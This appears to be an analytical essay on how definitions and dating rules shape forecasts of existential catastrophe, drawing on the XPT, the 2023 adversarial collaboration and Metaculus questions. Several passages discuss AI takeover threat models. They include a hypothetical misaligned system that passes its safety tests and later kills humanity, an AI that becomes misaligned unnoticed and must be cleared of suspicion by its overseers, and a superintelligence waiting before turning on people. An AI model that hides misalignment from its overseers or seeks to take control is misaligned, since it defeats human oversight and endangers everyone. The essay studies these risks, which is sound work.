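People disagree most about the plateau. Cremer and Kemp describe a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. On Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be, because the future might otherwise hold far more lives. Cremer and Kemp cite his estimate that there could be 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives if our descendants spread through space, compared with the 10<sup>16</sup> lives that Earth alone might support. Someone who simply adds up lives, and gives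 the larger figure even a one-in-a-million chance, expects 10<sup>52</sup> lives from it, and so would lose almost everything they value if humanity stayed on Earth. Someone who cares more about justice or freedom than about the number of lives may not see the plateau as a loss at all.

For Ord, whether a plateau counts as existential depends largely on why it lasts. If people could leave it at any time but never choose to, they arguably keep their potential but waste it. Convergence Analysis treats the case where humanity keeps its potential but doesn't use it well as a separate question. A definition based on expected value doesn't separate wasted potential from lost potential, because a future that people will predictably never choose adds almost nothing to expected value.

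Whether the replacement of humans by altered or digital descendants counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether our species matters in itself or only the kinds of minds it has. Greaves takes the second view and wouldn't call the replacement a catastrophe if the successors were intelligent and sentient. Greaves might even accept a takeover by AI that feels nothing, if that AI created many other beings with good lives. Cremer and Kemp would rather study risks to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom has argued that permanently ruling out a posthuman transformation could itself be an existential catastrophe. One forecaster might therefore count the replacement of humans while another counts its prevention. They would also need to know whether digital minds are conscious, a factual question that nobody yet knows how to settle.

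The stable world dictatorship is the least controversial case if the regime is cruel. But one of Bostrom's examples from 2002 is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to permanently stop technological progress. Bostrom compares this to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its citizens docile and mostly content. Supporters of the movement might agree with Bostrom about how the regime would work and how long it would last, but still call it a success because they think contentment makes up for the loss of freedom and progress.

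Whether a voluntary decline to zero counts as existential depends on whether it is bad that happy people never come to exist. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would fall to zero in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone dying early. Torres, writing about extinction caused by superintelligent AI, distinguishes three positions that also apply here. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a painless, voluntary decline might be fine. On further-loss views, the absence of future people, or of what they would have achieved, is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's disappearance would be better than its survival. Bostrom allowed for this last possibility in 2002. He wrote that voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster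 if it really were better not to exist, so it would count only if the choice were mistaken.

Whether losing half of humanity's potential counts as existential depends mostly on where the threshold is set. An example would be an event that permanently barred our descendants from half the galaxies they could otherwise have settled. Greaves says that a "large fraction" could mean 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice is partly arbitrary, and it can greatly change the estimate of a forecaster who expects many moderately bad outcomes. Any threshold for single events can also miss a series of smaller losses. Two events that each destroy 40% of the remaining potential will together destroy 64%, but neither passes a threshold of 50%.

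### Same facts, different totals

Suppose Grace and Hugo agree on the probability of everything that might happen this century. Both give a 1% chance to extinction with no successors, 2% to a permanent dictatorship, 4% to digital successors replacing humans, 8% to a permanent plateau and 85% to none of these. Grace counts only extinction and dictatorship as existential and reports a total risk of 3%. Hugo counts all four outcomes and reports 15%. Sharing more evidence about politics or technology won't close the gap, since they already agree about both. Averaging their answers gives 9%, which isn't the probability of existential catastrophe under either definition.

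The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed how much one person's forecast can change with the outcome being forecast. In 2023, tired of being misread, he published separate estimates for several versions of "a really bad outcome from AI". In these estimates, powerful AI means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

| Event | Time limit | Probability |
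|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, total | None stated | 22% |
| Humans build AI systems that take over | Before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete | 15% |
| AI built by humans doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds does | "Some day further down the line" | 7% |
| Most humans die, total | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
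| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or humanity driving itself crazy. The table gives no time limit for takeover, but Christiano later explained that almost all of the 22% falls within the same ten years.

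So Christiano could honestly have answered a question about AI "doom" with 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is an estimate of extinction risk, because even the forecasts of mass death count any outcome in which more than half of humanity dies. Of the 46 percentage points, 26 are for futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, and 11 of those 26 come from AI takeovers. Christiano defines a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about helping them. Christiano expects this to be bad on average but allows that it may not be objectively terrible. A reader who accepted all of Christiano's forecasts but didn't mind AI rule as long as most people survived would report 35% instead of 46%.

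Christiano also warned that the figures were best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and that an answer of 50% might be 33% or 66% on another day. That range is twofold, while changing the event being forecast raises the answer more than fourfold, from 11% to 46%. Christiano's ten-year limit starts when powerful AI arrives, so turning these figures into a total risk by 2100 also requires a forecast of when it will arrive.

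The forum post *Against if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives a much lower p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It adds about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment in which AI plays some other part. But its author doesn't think most of the value at stake would be lost through extinction. Someone with these views might report a far higher total than 2.6% under a definition based on expected value.

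### Broad or narrow?

A broad definition is more useful for deciding what to do. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's suggestion that preventing some future catastrophes might require extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could then take over. If forecasters estimated only the chance of extinction, their total would leave out the risk of permanent tyranny, and surveillance might seem to have no downside. Christiano's estimates of mass death alone would similarly leave out more than half of the bad futures in the 46%.

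The advantage of a narrow definition is that people can agree on whether the event has happened. Cremer and Kemp complain that the broad definitions don't specify how severe a loss must be, or how likely it must be to last. They also find Ord's plan for humanity circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a "Long Reflection" working out what its potential is, but they ask how we can identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. They recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are good.

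Broad definitions also cause misunderstandings. Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour a broad definition of existential risk, but advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction.

Narrow questions still involve some value judgements. For instance, someone writing a question about extinction has to decide whether digital descendants count as survivors. But they can settle that in advance with a sentence in the question.

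Greaves describes a compromise in which a writer replaces evaluative terms with descriptions of the outcomes that seem to matter most. Instead of asking about "dystopia", a question might ask whether one government will rule everyone on Earth for fifty years without a break. Tournament designers have mostly used a simpler measure, the number of people who die or survive. Descriptive questions are much easier to judge than evaluative ones, but they could all resolve "no" if humanity lost its future in a way that no writer had foreseen.

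## On what date does an existential catastrophe happen?

Two forecasters who agree on what counts as an existential catastrophe can still date the same one to different years, because a catastrophe may take decades to unfold and people may lose their last chance to prevent it long before anyone dies. The choice of date also affects the total risk before a given year. If a disaster becomes unstoppable in 2090 and kills the last person in 2110, it counts toward the risk before 2100 if forecasters date it to when it becomes unstoppable, but not if they date it to the last death.

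### Five dates in one scenario

Suppose AI kills everyone. In 2034, governments give up on an agreement to restrain AI development, which by then was the only plan that could have worked. In 2038, a company releases a misaligned system that has passed all its safety tests. In 2047, investigators find out what the system is doing and that nobody can stop it. Mass deaths begin in 2048, and the last survivor dies in 2061.

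| Year | What happens | Type of date |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | The last real chance of prevention passes | Point of no return |
| 2038 | The company releases the system | Triggering event |
| 2047 | Investigators discover the danger | First time observers could know |
| 2049 | Deaths pass 10% of humanity | Crossing of a threshold |
| 2061 | The last person dies | Extinction |

By the end of 2040, the catastrophe has happened according to the first two dates but not the other three. By the end of 2050, it has happened according to all but the last.

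The dates can come in a different order. In a pandemic, the release of the pathogen comes first, and the point of no return follows when containment fails, perhaps weeks later. With an asteroid, astronomers might know the day of impact while there is still time to launch a deflection mission.

### The case for the point of no return

Ord dates catastrophes with delayed effects to the point of no return. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as saying that for risks like climate change, his estimates refer to "the point of no return coming within 100 years". His one in six estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years therefore includes disasters that become unavoidable this century but strike much later.

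The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made the same case for AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written for people who use AI forecasts to plan their careers. He dates the takeover to the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That day may come years before AIs firmly control the world, so someone who plans around the later date may choose a career in which they can't contribute in time. In the scenario above, someone who began six years of training in 2031 would finish a year before the company released the system, but three years too late to help.

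Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late before any AI holds political power:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and there isn't time to persuade rival developers not to build and release their own.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

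The third example is the most surprising, because AI in it is very capable only at persuasion. Kokotajlo's rule would date the takeover to before anyone had built an AI that could take over.

Kokotajlo later added that AI is only one possible cause of a point of no return, and that people deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider when nuclear war or a pandemic might make their plans useless.

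One participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread used the same rule and based the forecast on when AGI would arrive, in effect treating its arrival as the point of no return. Another thought superintelligence would most likely arrive in the 2030s but gave a higher risk of catastrophe for the 2040s (11%) than for the 2030s (8%), partly because a superintelligence might need time to acquire the means to destroy humanity, or might wait before turning on people. Averaging these two forecasts would mix the date of losing control with the date of the attack.

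### Too late for whom?

One reader of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected in the comments that a point of no return depends on what people can do about the danger. The reader gave the example of a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground and a net that can catch it only below a certain momentum. A net that can withstand 4.9 kg·m/s can catch the ball during the first half second of its fall, and one twice as strong can catch it for a full second, so working out when it becomes too late requires knowing the net's strength.

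Kokotajlo replied that the essay had made the date relative to a "we", a person or group with some influence to lose. That answers the objection for someone planning their own career, but it doesn't help much with a public forecast. A government can do things that a research group can't, so its point of no return may come years later. A question writer would have to specify whose options count before asking many people for the date.

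The writer would also have to decide whether an option counts if nobody is willing to use it. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes a "soft" point of no return, after which people could in theory still turn the AI systems off but no longer have the political will. A commenter replied that political will comes and goes. For example, China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten nuclear war over it, even if no government had seemed interested the year before. The post's author answered that the soft point comes only when institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This definition is coherent, but it makes the date much harder to recognise, because an observer would have to judge whether a government that doesn't want to act now ever will.

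Another commenter on the post looked for the point of no return in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's overseers must decide whether to trust an AI called Agent-4. In the ending where they keep racing, the commenter put it at the moment they clear Agent-4 of suspicion. If nobody had caught Agent-4, the commenter would have put it earlier, at the decisions that let the AI become misaligned without anyone noticing, such as spending too little computing power on safety checks. Catching Agent-4 moved the point later because it gave people another chance.

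### A gradual loss, or one already in the past

Kokotajlo concedes that influence over the future might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also allows for AI catastrophes that build up gradually, and its definition of existential risk includes an "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive", which has no obvious date.

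For a pessimist, most of the loss may already have happened. The reader who gave the falling-ball example argued that anyone who expects AI to go badly soon should think humanity lost some of its chances when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work for alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if AI can't be aligned, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about his computing machine.

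Taken literally, this view makes the total-risk question ambiguous. A forecaster who is 95% sure that humanity is doomed could answer "95%" to a question about catastrophe by 2100, or could say that the catastrophe happened years ago and give a probability near zero for the years ahead.

Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so by definition the point of no return can't be in the past. But then the date can keep moving depending on when the question is asked. Suppose people's influence halves every decade, and the point of no return comes when they have lost 90% of the influence they had when the forecaster was asked. That takes about 33 years, so a forecaster asked in 2027 would say 2060 and one asked in 2037 would say 2070, even though both describe the same decline. A question writer could prevent this by specifying a baseline year.

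Determinism also makes it hard to date a catastrophe. If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, any catastrophe that will happen was already unavoidable when the universe began. Greaves considers a definition on which an existential catastrophe happens between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated from the objective chances at each time, is much lower at the later time. In a deterministic universe, the fundamental physical chance of the actual future is always 1, so the expected value never falls and no catastrophe ever happens by this definition.

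Greaves therefore suggests using the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of the world. People sensibly say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even if the laws of physics already determine the result. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Forecasters can speak of losing control in this sense too, though Greaves notes that the answer might depend on whether they describe the world in terms of, for example, biology, psychology or social science.

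Even with ordinary chances, the definition can produce a catastrophe that has no date. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by 10% every decade from 2030, and any loss of more than half counts as existential. No single decade's loss is large enough to qualify, but the total loss by 2100 is 52%. By this definition, an existential catastrophe happens between 2030 and 2100 but not in any one of the seven decades.

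### When could anyone know?

People living through the point of no return may not notice it. Convergence Analysis quotes Christiano's description of one way AI could go wrong, in which "there may not be any discrete point" where people agree that things have gone wrong. In Greaves's secret lock-in, most people might reasonably stay hopeful for the rest of their lives.

People might not be able to settle the date even in hindsight. In the scenario with five dates, a historian in 2050 could easily look up when the company released the system. But the point of no return, which is the most useful date for planning, is probably the hardest to judge. To confirm that it was 2034, the historian would have to show that nothing people might have tried in 2035 would have worked. The triggering event and the number of deaths are much easier to establish.

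### What a delay does to the total

The delay between losing control and extinction can change the total risk a great deal. Assume that humanity loses control of AI by 2100 with a probability of 20%, spread evenly over the 70 years from 2030 to 2100, and that extinction always follows exactly 30 years later. For extinction to happen by 2100, the loss of control has to come by 2070, which covers 40 of the 70 years. So the probability of extinction by 2100 is

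20% × 40/70 ≈ 11%.

Someone who dates the catastrophe by the loss of control reports 20%, and someone who dates it by the last death reports 11%, although they agree about everything that will happen. Other delays give these results:

| Delay before extinction | Extinction by 2100 | Median year of extinction, given extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2065 |
| 10 years | 17% | 2070 |
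| 30 years | 11% | 2080 |
| 50 years | 6% | 2090 |
| 70 years | 0% | none |

The median year moves by only half the delay, because the forecast excludes extinctions that fall after its horizon. A reader who compared a median of 2065 for losing control with one of 2080 for extinction might conclude that extinction follows loss of control by 15 years, when the true delay is 30.

How much a delay changes the total risk depends on how close the danger is to the forecast's horizon. If the whole 20% fell between 2030 and 2050, a 30-year delay would move it to 2060–2080. The total by 2100 would still be 20%, but the total by 2050 would fall from 20% to zero.

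For the same reason, the dating rule matters most in forecasts with short horizons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Read literally, this is the chance that the last person dies by September 2036. If a forecaster gives those odds and thinks extinction would take at least five years after humanity loses control, they must also put the odds of losing control by September 2031 at over 10%. A 10% chance of reaching that point of no return by 2036 would be a much less alarming forecast.

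### Losses that have to be permanent

A collapse of civilisation is existential only if humanity never recovers, so nobody can tell at the start whether it will count. Greaves makes the same point about a totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living shortly after the takeover can at most call it a probable existential catastrophe, since the regime might still fall. Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover counts immediately.

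Under definitions that require actual permanence, forecasters can date a collapse to the year it began, once it has proved permanent, or to the year when observers have enough evidence that it is permanent, which may be much later. Suppose a collapse in 2060 has a 20% chance of being permanent, and that otherwise humanity has the same chance of recovering each year, with a median wait of 200 years. After 400 years without recovery, the chance that the collapse is permanent has risen only to 50%. It doesn't reach 99% until roughly the year 3790, about 1,700 years after the collapse.

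Under the second rule, the total risk from permanent collapse by 2100 is practically zero, however dangerous the century is. Dating a collapse by its start gives a more useful number. A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of a collapse this century, and a 20% chance that such a collapse would be permanent, reports 1%. One follow-up to the XPT dated collapses this way, counting those that begin before 2100 and last a million years.

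### Deaths on both sides of the horizon

Counting deaths avoids the question of permanence but still leaves some uncertainty about dates. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks Metaculus users about a fall of that size during any period of five years or less. The 413 forecasters put the chance at 35%. The question is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100, so it leaves out nearly all of 2100, which a question about "the end of 2100" would include.

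A war could begin in 2098 and reduce the population by 6% before the question closes and by another 6% over the following two years. The total fall would pass 10% within five years, but only after the deadline. Someone dating the catastrophe by its trigger would say "yes", while someone dating it by the threshold would say "no". A separate Metaculus question, about when an AI catastrophe will happen if one does, uses the threshold. Its answer is the first day on which at least 10% of humanity has died within five years.

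Some disasters never cross the threshold. A population that shrinks by 9% every five years will halve in about 37 years without ever falling by 10% within five years.

For a horizon as distant as 2100, catastrophes that are triggered before the deadline but reach the threshold after it make little difference to the total. If forecasters spread the 35% evenly over 2027 through 2099, each year would get about half a percentage point, and a typical two-year gap between the trigger and the threshold would change the total by about one point. With a horizon only three years away, the same gap would cut the total from about 1.4% to 0.5%.

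## How have forecasting tournaments defined the event, and what numbers followed?

Most tournament organisers have defined the event by the number of people who die or survive. The published numbers come mainly from the XPT, a smaller study that followed it in 2023, and public questions on Metaculus. Their thresholds range from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of everyone.

### The XPT

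The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. Participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, which wrote down the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers offered money for accuracy and persuasion.

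Participants estimated the chances of a catastrophe and of extinction. A catastrophe had the usual threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Extinction meant the population falling below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive an "extinction" and perhaps repopulate the Earth.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history has reached even the lower threshold. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over several decades. If the deaths were spread evenly over thirty years, fewer than 4% of people would have died in any five-year period.

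These were the median forecasts for 2100, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute for all causes and by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
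| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The expert figures for AI come only from the AI experts, while those for all causes come from experts in every field.

As the event narrows from catastrophe to extinction, the ratio between the two groups' estimates grows from about 2 to 6. But the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 5, because both groups think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe. Whether the groups disagree more or less about extinction therefore depends on whether one uses the ratio or the gap.

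If every extinction begins as a catastrophe, the experts' medians imply that 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply 11%. The sixfold gap between their extinction forecasts then combines a 2.2-fold disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen with a 2.7-fold disagreement about whether it would kill nearly everyone. For AI, the implied shares are much closer, at 25% and 18%, so most of that disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. These ratios of group medians are only a rough guide to what any one person thinks.

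Several teams argued about whether anyone would survive. Some forecasters pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect of something else, such as lowering atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding.

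The threshold also changes which danger looks worse. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. The institute describes the two groups as closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. That is true in percentage points, but in ratios they disagree about nuclear extinction almost as much as about AI extinction.

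About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert medians may be higher than a random sample of specialists would have given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

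### The XPT's small print

Participants forecasting extinction from AI had to decide what counted as AI causing it. In their written arguments, teams included indirect routes, such as a pathogen designed by an AI, or a nuclear war that began because armed forces had used AI in their planning. A forecaster could plausibly count such a war under both AI and nuclear weapons, but then their forecasts for the separate causes may add up to more than their forecast for the total risk.

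Some disasters fell outside the single-cause questions. The organisers excluded natural pathogens from their question about extinction from natural causes, so a natural plague that killed everyone would count toward the total but not toward the natural-causes question.

Participants also answered a date question about the year in which humans would go extinct. For this the organisers wrote a rule about who is human. A biological creature qualifies if it passes any one of three tests:

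- It descends from humans alive in 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births.
- It could mate with humans from 2022 and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of an imaginary panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

Under the first test, our descendants would still count as human even if they evolved into something we wouldn't recognise. Digital minds would not count, however much they resembled us, because they aren't biological. If everyone moved into computers and lived happily there, the question would resolve as human extinction, although Greaves would not call that a catastrophe. Williams reports that forecasters disagreed about whether such post-human beings would emerge.

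The superforecasters' median year of extinction was 15,000, with a 90% interval from 2250 to 1,640,000. The experts' median was 6261, with a 90% interval from 2080 to 4,750,000.

The lower ends of these intervals fit the total-risk answers well. A 5% chance of extinction by 2080 is close to the experts' 6% by 2100, and a 5% chance by 2250 is compatible with the superforecasters' 1% by 2100. If the annual risk were constant, the superforecasters' median year of 15,000 would imply a risk of about 0.4% by 2100, and the experts' median of 6261 would imply about 1.3%. Both groups gave much higher risks, so they apparently expect this century to be more dangerous than the typical later one.

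A separate public survey of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, gave a median extinction year of 2500. The graduates also expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take about 70 years, ending four centuries before 2500. One reader of Williams's write-up suspected that the graduates had imagined an extinction scenario or two and guessed a year. The mismatch makes that plausible, though nobody collected the graduates' reasons.

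Participants also forecast the risk of extinction caused by AI for earlier dates. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so they placed more than nine-tenths of this century's risk after 2050.

Despite the tournament's name, none of these questions was about existential catastrophe, probably because deaths are easier to define than lost potential. The closest question to dystopia was about the share of the world's people living under autocratic governments, which was about 71% in 2022. The median forecast for 2100 was 55% among experts and 65.5% among superforecasters. The experts were therefore more worried about extinction but more hopeful about political freedom, so a question that included permanent tyranny might have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together. However, widespread autocracy is very different from a single regime that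 no one can ever remove.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Few people changed their minds during the XPT. Some readers thought that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on AI or had not met anyone who could make the case for worrying about it. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people in two groups of 11. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%.

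Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and joined video calls where each person had to summarise the other's view.

This time the main question was about existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. It could happen in either of two ways:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Civilisation collapses and never recovers, which means that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years without a break. The million years must begin before 2100.

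Under the economic test, a world with hundreds of millions of people can count as an existential catastrophe. If 400 million farmers each produced $2,000 worth of goods a year, the world economy would total $800 billion. A million years at that level would meet this definition, though it would not be a collapse in Ord's narrower sense.

The organisers had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. Josh Rosenberg explained why they didn't in the comments on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary of the project. After interviewing experts and trying several drafts, the team could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia", and had even more trouble with the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what worried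 them, so the team kept those two and dropped the rest.

The new criteria are clearer than Ord's, since two forecasters reading them will picture nearly the same set of futures, which may not happen with the word "dystopia". They are no easier to apply in practice, because nobody in 2100 could check the million-year condition.

The median skeptic initially gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group, so the ranges nearly overlapped.

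The ratio between the final medians is about 170, far larger than any in the XPT, mostly because the organisers chose people because they disagreed. But the ratio between the means is only about 50, with 23.8% for the concerned group and 0.46% for the skeptics.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which the definition excluded. That person's forecast fell partly for this reason, and that part of the drop gives others little reason to feel reassured.

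### What happened when the question grew wider

The organisers also tried other outcomes and a longer horizon:

| Event | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

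Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups' forecasts were closer together for 60% deaths than for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts was smaller, but the gap in percentage points was 50% larger. The groups were still far apart by either measure, so their disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

The severe outcomes in the last row were extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The two groups almost agreed on this question. But it differed from the main question in both its outcomes and its time horizon, and the published medians do not show how much each difference contributed to the near-agreement.

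The 60% question allows a rough estimate of how much of each group's risk for the millennium falls before 2100. If all the deaths it covers also counted among the severe outcomes, the concerned group's 32% by 2100 would be four-fifths of their total for the millennium, while the skeptics' 1% would be a thirtieth of theirs. That assumption is only approximate, because the population outcome covers only misalignment, while the 60% question covers any deaths that AI causes. The estimate agrees with the report's account, in which the concerned group concentrates its probability before 2100 and the skeptics spread theirs more evenly. The skeptics may also have put much of their 30% on low well-being, which the 60% question leaves out.

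Both groups think AI is dangerous over a thousand years, but someone who hears only their answers for 2100 will conclude that only one group is terrified of it. One skeptic wrote during the project that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The disagreement over timing was even clearer when participants were asked for a date. They gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Yet the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still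 need people.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether displacement would include people following the advice of AIs that really represented their interests, or gradually turning themselves into artificial minds. Rosenberg agreed that the wording allowed for good outcomes and was ambiguous about merging with AI. The team had added the question because some people said their greatest fear was takeover rather than mass death.

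The concerned group's answers suggest how much the definition matters. Someone who held both of their median views would think displacement more likely than not by 2045, but would put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. They would therefore give at least a 30% chance to futures in which AI is in charge and humanity has neither died out nor collapsed. The study didn't establish how much of that probability the group assigned to good futures.

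### Metaculus

Metaculus users have forecast similar events since 2017. Tamay's Ragnarök series starts with the 10% fall in population, to which users gave a 35% chance. That is higher than either group's figure for catastrophe in the XPT, although the Metaculus threshold is in one respect harder to reach. The XPT required more than 10% of people to die, while Metaculus requires the population to shrink by 10% after counting births. With about 130 million births and 60 million ordinary deaths a year, the population grows by roughly 4% in five years, so a disaster that killed 11% over that time might not be enough if births continued as usual. The wording therefore can't explain why the Metaculus figure is higher.

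In further questions in the series, forecasters assume that a catastrophe with a particular cause has happened and estimate the chance of near-extinction, defined as a population fall of at least 95% within 25 years. The forecasts are 30% for AI, 1% for a climate disaster and 23.9% for "other" risks, though only 34 people answered the question about "other" risks. The total risk of near-extinction from AI is the 30% multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe and by the chance that AI is its cause. XPT participants estimated this total directly.

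A fall of 95% would leave about 400 million people, more than the population of the United States. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a question on Metaculus, sets a much stricter test, under which a single living human is enough for a "no". In October 2025 the forecast was 1%, from about 1,800 forecasters. On another question, 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 22% within the following 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100.

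These answers fit together fairly well. If nearly all extinctions happen in that way, 1% for extinction and 22% for the last step imply about a 4.5% chance that the population falls below 400 million. That is about an eighth of the 35% for a 10% fall, which is plausible given the forecasts for separate causes. But different people answered each question, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the same threshold as the XPT. The median of its 44 forecasts is 1%, between the 0.38% from the XPT's superforecasters and the 3% from its AI experts. The mean is 19.1%, about what 35 forecasts of 1% and nine of 90% would give, so a sizeable minority of the forecasters probably think AI is likely to kill nearly everyone.

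Metaculus also asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. In October 2025 the median forecast was February 2046, with a range from May 2033 to 2086. If the yearly risk were low and constant, the median would have been in the early 2160s, so the 71 forecasters thought that extinction from AI, if it comes before 2300, will come early in that period. The XPT superforecasters' answer of the year 15,000 is compatible with this because they were dating extinction from any cause, without assuming that it would happen before 2300.

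### Takeovers with survivors

The table shows how five of these definitions treat some imagined outcomes. In every disaster, the deaths come within five years and before 2100.

| Outcome | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | 2023 existential catastrophe | Metaculus 95% fall | Metaculus extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% die and humanity recovers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 300 million survive and recover after 1,000 years | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
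| 3,000 survive and recover after 10,000 years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 500,000 survive and never recover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI or a dictator takes control forever and few people die | No | No | No | No | No |

Under the XPT's extinction threshold, a disaster can count even if humanity later recovers, and one from which humanity never recovers may not count. The 2023 definition classifies both cases as Ord would. None of the five counts the permanent loss of control in the last row, no matter how cruel the new rulers are.

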